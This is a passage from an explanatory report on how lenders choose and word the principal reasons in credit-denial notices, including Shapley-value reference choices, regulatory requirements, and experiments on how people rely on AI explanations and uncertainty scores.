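The table shows one applicant, whom Sudjianto and Burakov chose because the change was unusually large. "Revolving credit" covers the applicant's credit limit, balance and share of the limit in use.

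| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of credit limit in use (applicant: 53%) | 53% | 27% |
| References with an account at least 30 days late (applicant: yes) | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in log-odds, including three other groups | 1.76 | 1.75 |

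The random references used as much of their credit as the applicant but had fewer late payments, so late payments became the main reason. The similar references had all paid late at some point, so the main reason became the applicant's heavier use of credit. The model, the application and the size of the gap were practically the same in both cases.

The 0.40 for credit history is also surprising, because the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. In this simulation, people who use a lot of their credit are riskier if their accounts are old. Sudjianto and Burakov built this pattern in deliberately and don't claim it holds for real borrowers. But if a lender's model had learned the pattern and credit history was a principal reason for the denial, the lender would have to mention it in the notice, even if it seemed strange to the applicant.

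Limit, balance and use are in one group because any two of them determine the third. Grouping them avoids impossible records, but the lender can't tell from a single contribution for "revolving credit" whether to write "high balance", "low limit" or "high use of available credit". It has to look at the values themselves. In the example, the applicant's limit was close to the similar references' average but the balance was twice their average, which points to high use of available credit. Adding up separate Shapley values for the three features generally doesn't give the group's contribution.

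### Which choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues examine the Wells Fargo procedure and find good reasons to choose a reference near the threshold. A notice has to explain why the lender denied the loan instead of approving it, and one of the commentary's two methods uses people who only just passed as the reference. Such a reference also shows applicants more clearly where they fell short. By this argument, the procedure is acceptable, but the very safe reference in Nair and colleagues' example is a poor choice.

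The law doesn't require a reference near the threshold, since the commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. The argument for using one also doesn't help a lender choose between the two sets of references in the table, because everyone in both sets had only just passed. So even a lender that follows the best-supported reading can change the main reason it gives many applicants by changing how it picks the references.

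How to treat features that act together is also an open question. Baseline Shapley divides their joint effect among them, so each can rank below a reason whose correction would help the applicant less. This ranking is right if principal reasons are those that account for a large share of the gap, but it can be wrong if they are those the applicant would benefit most from correcting. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the commentary doesn't settle the question, and that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to justify it in light of the notice's purposes.

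### Hidden assumptions in the reasons

Even accurate reasons may be hard to act on. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind them:

- Changing a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The lender can compare different features, such as income and length of employment, using only how they vary in its training data.
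- The advice can ignore the rest of the applicant's life.
- The model stays the same, a change in a feature always pushes the score in the same direction, and the only possible outcomes are yes and no.

For example, an applicant whose notice mentions low income might move to a better-paid job. This resets their length of employment, so the model may deny them again. If they wait for a raise in their current job, their income and length of employment both increase, and they may need a smaller raise than they expected. The lender can't see this by changing only the income in the application.

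The assumption that the model stays the same is also doubtful, because retraining can change which reasons matter most.

Barocas and colleagues also warn that choosing which reasons to disclose gives the lender power over the applicant that it could use in its own interest. The ban on leaving out principal reasons limits this power, but the lender still chooses the method for identifying those reasons. The lender could give applicants more reasons or let them see how changes would affect the decision, but this might eventually reveal the model.

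Principal reasons differ from counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. A counterfactual is more useful to someone who wants to reapply, but it can leave out a serious weakness because another was easier to fix. Principal reasons better show what counted against the applicant, but they show less about how close the applicant came to approval, especially when the lender compares that applicant with the average one.

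### European law

Counterfactual explanations have attracted particular interest in Europe. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues described a long debate over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. An EU working party had concluded that the law requires at least explanations of specific decisions, and some legal scholars argued that counterfactuals could meet this requirement.

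The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A lender with European customers should check its letters against both, because a notice written for Regulation B may not be enough. It should also check when Article 86 starts to apply to it.

### Saying that a decision was close

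The CFPB's commentary doesn't say whether a lender may tell the applicant in the notice that the decision was close. It allows the lender to describe the denial in any words, so it seems to permit a true statement that the decision was close, as long as the notice also gives the principal reasons. But the lender doesn't have to include one, since it doesn't even have to say how a factor counted.

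Telling applicants that a decision was close helps them know whether correcting a single problem or error could be enough for approval. But they may take "close" as a promise. The applicant at 0.52 might reapply immediately, which would add another recent credit application to their record and count against them.

The lender could benefit from finding errors that made it reject good customers, and from receiving fewer hopeless applications. It might also face more disputes from people who learn that they were almost approved. If many applicants compared their letters, they could work out roughly where the threshold is. And if employees decided case by case when to call a denial close, they might treat similar applicants differently.

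The lender can prevent that last problem with a fixed rule, such as calling a denial close whenever the calibrated interval includes the threshold. The other drawbacks seem smaller than the benefit to applicants, particularly because one purpose of the notice is to help them correct errors. A lender worried about revealing its threshold can leave out the percentages and still say that the decision was close.

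When a close case falls into a scoring system's "gray band" and a person then reviews and denies the application, the commentary requires the lender to give reasons from both the scoring system and the person's review. The lender can't list only the model's top four reasons.

### Listing tied reasons

The commentary doesn't require the lender to rank its reasons, so two tied reasons can appear in the same list. A tie between the fourth and fifth reasons, such as high debt and recent credit applications, is harder to handle. The limit of four is only guidance, but the lender may not leave out a principal reason, so it should list all five if both tied reasons are principal.

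A fifth reason gives the applicant one more thing to check for errors, though it may draw attention away from the others. When the difference between two reasons is too small to measure reliably, listing both is safer for the lender than dropping one.

In the deployed model, debt contributes 0.25 and recent credit applications contribute 0.20, so it would be inaccurate to write that they "counted equally" in this decision, even if retraining the model changes their order. The notice can list both without ranking them, and the lender can keep the retrained models' results in its records.

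## Testing what readers conclude from explanations and uncertainty

A denial notice can follow every rule in Regulation B and still give the applicant a false idea of how close the decision was. To find out whether it does, the lender has to show its explanations to people and check what they conclude.

### How to run a test

An applicant has to understand a decision the lender has already made, so the lender could test its letters by giving one group of people the letter for the applicant at 0.52 and another group the letter for the applicant at 0.79. It could ask both groups whether the decision was close and whether fixing one problem would have been enough for approval, then check their answers by rerunning the model.

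A loan officer who sees the model's recommendation has a different task, which is to decide whether to follow it. Researchers have mostly tested people in this position, so their results are only indirect evidence about applicants. A lender could test its own loan officers as follows:

1. Choose past applications with known outcomes, including many near the threshold. These supply plenty of wrong recommendations.
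2. Divide the officers into groups at random. One group sees only the recommendation, another also sees the reasons, and a third sees the reasons and the uncertainty.
3. Have every officer decide each case and state how confident they are.
4. For each group, calculate how often officers follow right recommendations and how often they correct wrong ones.
5. Compare officers' confidence in their right decisions with their confidence in their wrong ones.

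The two rates in step 4 determine how accurate the decisions are:

accuracy = share of right advice × rate of following it + share of wrong advice × rate of correcting it.

Suppose the model is right on 60% of the test cases. One group follows 90% of the right recommendations and corrects 15% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 54% + 6% = 60%. Another group follows 70% and corrects 45%, which gives 42% + 18%, also 60%. The groups are equally accurate, but the first mostly follows the model. If the model is then used on unfamiliar applicants and is right on only 30% of them, the first group's accuracy falls to 37.5% and the second's to 52.5%, assuming each group's rates of following and correcting stay the same.

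Step 5 shows whether confidence helps to separate right decisions from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. Suppose officers who see only the recommendation are 70% confident on average when they are right and 55% when they are wrong, while officers who also see the reasons are 80% and 65% confident. The second group is more confident, but the gap is still 15 points, so their confidence is no more useful for choosing which decisions to check.

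### Why trust ratings are not enough

Researchers often only ask people how much they trust a system. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found an effect that asking this would not have revealed. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's moral judgement with its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers removed a necessary step from some of the reasoning, added a contradiction or an invented detail to some, and left the rest without errors. They also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" and "definitely".

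| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident than when it was neutral, but they didn't trust the system more. The percentages appear to include reasoning that had no errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors.

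People who agreed with the model's judgement tended to trust the system more (a correlation of 0.82) and report fewer errors. Readers who missed an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 from readers of error-free reasoning. Readers who noticed the error gave an average of 1.99. A high trust rating can therefore mean either that the reasoning was sound or that the reader missed an error.

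### Longer explanations and higher confidence

In a 301-person experiment that Steyvers and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This account comes from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. Koch suggests that people take length and fluency as signs of expertise.

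Another experiment measured confidence before and after each piece of help. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People first answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either text from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most. They could change their answer each time.

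| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer improved accuracy but didn't raise confidence. Reading the explanation then raised confidence slightly, by 0.20, with no gain in accuracy. Some of that rise may have come from having another chance to think, because no group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation.

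These results might suggest that shorter explanations are safer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model both saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the correct decision. The researchers told participants that the model didn't have this rating.

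One group saw no reasoning from the model, another saw a brief explanation with one line of argument, and a third saw an extensive explanation with three. Everyone first decided alone, then decided again after seeing the model's recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, same information | Agreement with the model, extra information | Accuracy gained from the extra information |
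|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Agreeing more with the model was reasonable in the first 20 rounds, because the model was more accurate than people with the same information. In the next 20 rounds, people who saw reasoning made less use of information that only they had. The brief and extensive versions of the reasoning had similar effects.

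A loan officer could make the same mistake. Reading the model's reasons for denial might lead the officer to give too little weight to something they know about the applicant, such as a recent move to a better-paid job. Experienced officers might behave differently, though, because the hiring task was artificial. A formula determined the right answers, and participants got no feedback.

Longer explanations can also mislead readers, so brevity alone doesn't explain their mistakes. The loan letter could include another page about the late payment and still omit the savings and the narrow margin.

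### Explanations that tell a story

Lenders may have a language model write the reasons for a decision as a short narrative because people find prose easier to read than a list of numbers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives improve decisions. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a cut-off. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw only this, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

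None of the explanations measurably improved accuracy or made confidence a better guide to accuracy. People followed the model more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This would explain why following a fairly accurate model more often did not make people more accurate.

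About 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the model, as were 31% of those who also saw the neutral explanation. The figures were 22.5% and 23.8% for the two persuasive versions, but these differences could be due to chance. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. A lender should therefore not assume that a well-written narrative will help its loan officers, though the experiment doesn't show that neutral prose does serious harm.

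### When explanations help people catch errors

Explanations did help in another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments. The researchers gave each of 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model's answers were right on six and wrong on four. To correct a wrong answer, people had to reject the model's option and choose the right one.

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
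|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both rates, and only the people who saw them were more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time. Those people still left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

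In a similar experiment with 100 people and visual puzzles, a language model's explanations gave no such advantage. People who saw them followed 84.2% of the model's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Accuracy in the groups with help from a model ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no reliable differences between them.

A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the words of an LSAT question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. But the explanations also came from different models, ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles, so the task may not be the only cause. Loan explanations could resemble either case. An officer can check "late payment in March" against the credit file, but can't tell from the file whether debt moved the score by +0.25.

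Koch reports a similar condition from a study by von Zahn and colleagues, which found that explanations can help people judge their own ability better when the explanations make clear how the model's reasoning differs from theirs. The lender could therefore have officers write down their own reasons before they see the model's.

### Showing uncertainty as a number

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether showing people the probability of each possible answer helped. On the visual puzzles, people who saw these probabilities corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers, the highest rate of any group, and had the highest accuracy, 60.5%. But the differences between this group and the others that had help from a model could be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities were slightly less accurate than people who saw only the answer. They gave the system an average trust rating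 of 4.00 out of 5, while people who read the expert's explanations were more accurate but gave it 3.80.

The probabilities seemed more useful for deciding who should answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if they had used the model's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the same people's answers, so the rule still needs to be tested with new participants. The result suggests that a lender may gain more by using uncertainty to choose which applications officers review than by printing it on every application.

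Some evidence suggests that numbers can directly help people make decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 study, in which people made better decisions with uncertainty information than with predictions alone. Given the mixed results from Cohen and colleagues, though, the benefit is plausible but not dependable.

The blood cell test provides much weaker evidence. Medical experts agreed with the model's wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, and *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* concludes from this that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But for half of the responses, the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, which suggested that the model was right. No group judged the images without scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores reduced or increased agreement. The 30 responses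 also came from only five people judging the same six images. Even if the responses were independent, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would run from about 22% to 58%.

The experts then saw which parts of the image made the model uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in right predictions and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. For wrong predictions with low scores, the effect was mixed. In four responses, experts reported more confidence in a wrong prediction, each time because the explanation matched their own doubts. An explanation of uncertainty can therefore increase someone's confidence in a mistake, although five experts are too few to show how often this happens.

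Confidence scores from different models can also mislead people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament. Each team answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems with their confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. On one question, one system wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The researchers reviewed recordings of the teams' discussions and found that confidence scores were the deciding factor in only 2.2% of the revised answers, and that 52.3% of those were right.

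Teams paid much more attention to whether the systems agreed. They switched to the systems' answer 82% of the time when both gave the same correct one, but only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one was right. Gor and colleagues report that decisions based on agreement were always correct, but this can't be true of every case, because they also found that teams sometimes gave up a correct answer when both systems agreed on a wrong one. Telling loan officers that "three of five retrained models would deny this loan" would probably influence them too, but retrained models can share the same mistake.

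### Explaining uncertainty in words

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether explaining in words why a model is uncertain adds anything to a percentage. Their 208 participants judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, everyone saw a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

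One group also read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, produced with Sun and colleagues' CLUE method, which points to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. A second group read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
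| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |

The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how often people used the verdicts, how confident they were in their decisions or how much they trusted the system. People who read about the uncertainty used fewer wrong verdicts than those who read about the verdict, but they also used fewer right ones. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium effect but may have missed a small one.

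This doesn't show that explaining uncertainty can never work. CLUE's explanations reflect the causes of a model's uncertainty only weakly, and one participant called some of the explanations contradictory. Readers also saw the percentage, so the experiment measured only what the words added to it.

The percentage may have made a difference. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with certainty above 50%, but only 46.5% of those below. However, the two groups covered different claims, only eight in all, and people may have had other reasons to hesitate over the low-certainty ones. The figure was also easy to misread. For a claim about windmills, the screen showed the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. Someone who took this as a 31% probability that the claim was false would conclude that it was probably true, the opposite of the verdict. A lender should test whether readers understand what its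 percentage refers to before testing whether it changes their decisions.

Warren and colleagues' trust results are hard to use because some of the reported correlations probably have the wrong sign. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more used its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.43, but the reported correlation within each of the three groups was negative. Both could be true only if the groups differed greatly in trust, which they didn't.

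The clearest effect was that many people who had an explanation in words didn't open all the documents. This saved them time but meant they relied more on the model's account of the evidence. Their decisions weren't noticeably worse here. But a loan officer who reads that an applicant's income is unsteady might leave the payslips unopened, and would then miss any mistake in how the model read them.

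### What readers add to an explanation

Readers also draw conclusions about things an explanation never mentions. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from their documents and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess where the evidence came from, using its format, language and especially its statistics. One participant reported usually siding with the model when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although no document named its source. Written comments like this don't show how common such guesses were, but they suggest that adding exact figures to a letter could make its reasons seem better supported than they are.

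People may also fill in missing steps in an argument. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 69.0% of readers reported an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction, 66.3% when it contained an invented detail, and only 39.4% when it left out a necessary step. Since 15.5% reported an error even when the reasoning had none, the true detection rate for missing steps was probably lower than 39.4%.

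Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have found the missing step too obvious to mention and filled it in without checking it. They didn't test this directly, and some readers may have been right that the step was unnecessary. Six language models that checked the same reasoning also missed many omissions, detecting between 30% and 68% of them, so a lender can't rely on a model to find what its letters leave out.

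An applicant who reads four reasons for denial in a lender's letter might assume that nothing counted in their favour, or that they would have to fix all four problems. Asking applicants whether the letter contains an error would not reveal either mistake, since all four reasons are true. The lender has to ask applicants what they think the letter left out.

### Explanations that point to evidence

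Readers can check an explanation more easily if it points to something they can see. Gor and colleagues found that when a system's explanation cited specific clues from the quiz question, teams were 12% more likely to switch appropriately to its answer. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so easier questions may have led to both better explanations and better decisions.

They also compared the features that predicted whether a system's answer was correct with those that predicted whether a team would choose it. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that a language model rated as coherent and as showing an understanding of the question. The teams' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or used the same words as the question. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both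 correctness and the teams' choices.

A lender could have its explanations quote the line of the credit file or payslip that each reason is based on. A quotation can be convincing even when it doesn't support the reason, so the lender should include some irrelevant quotations when it tests the explanations and see whether loan officers notice them.
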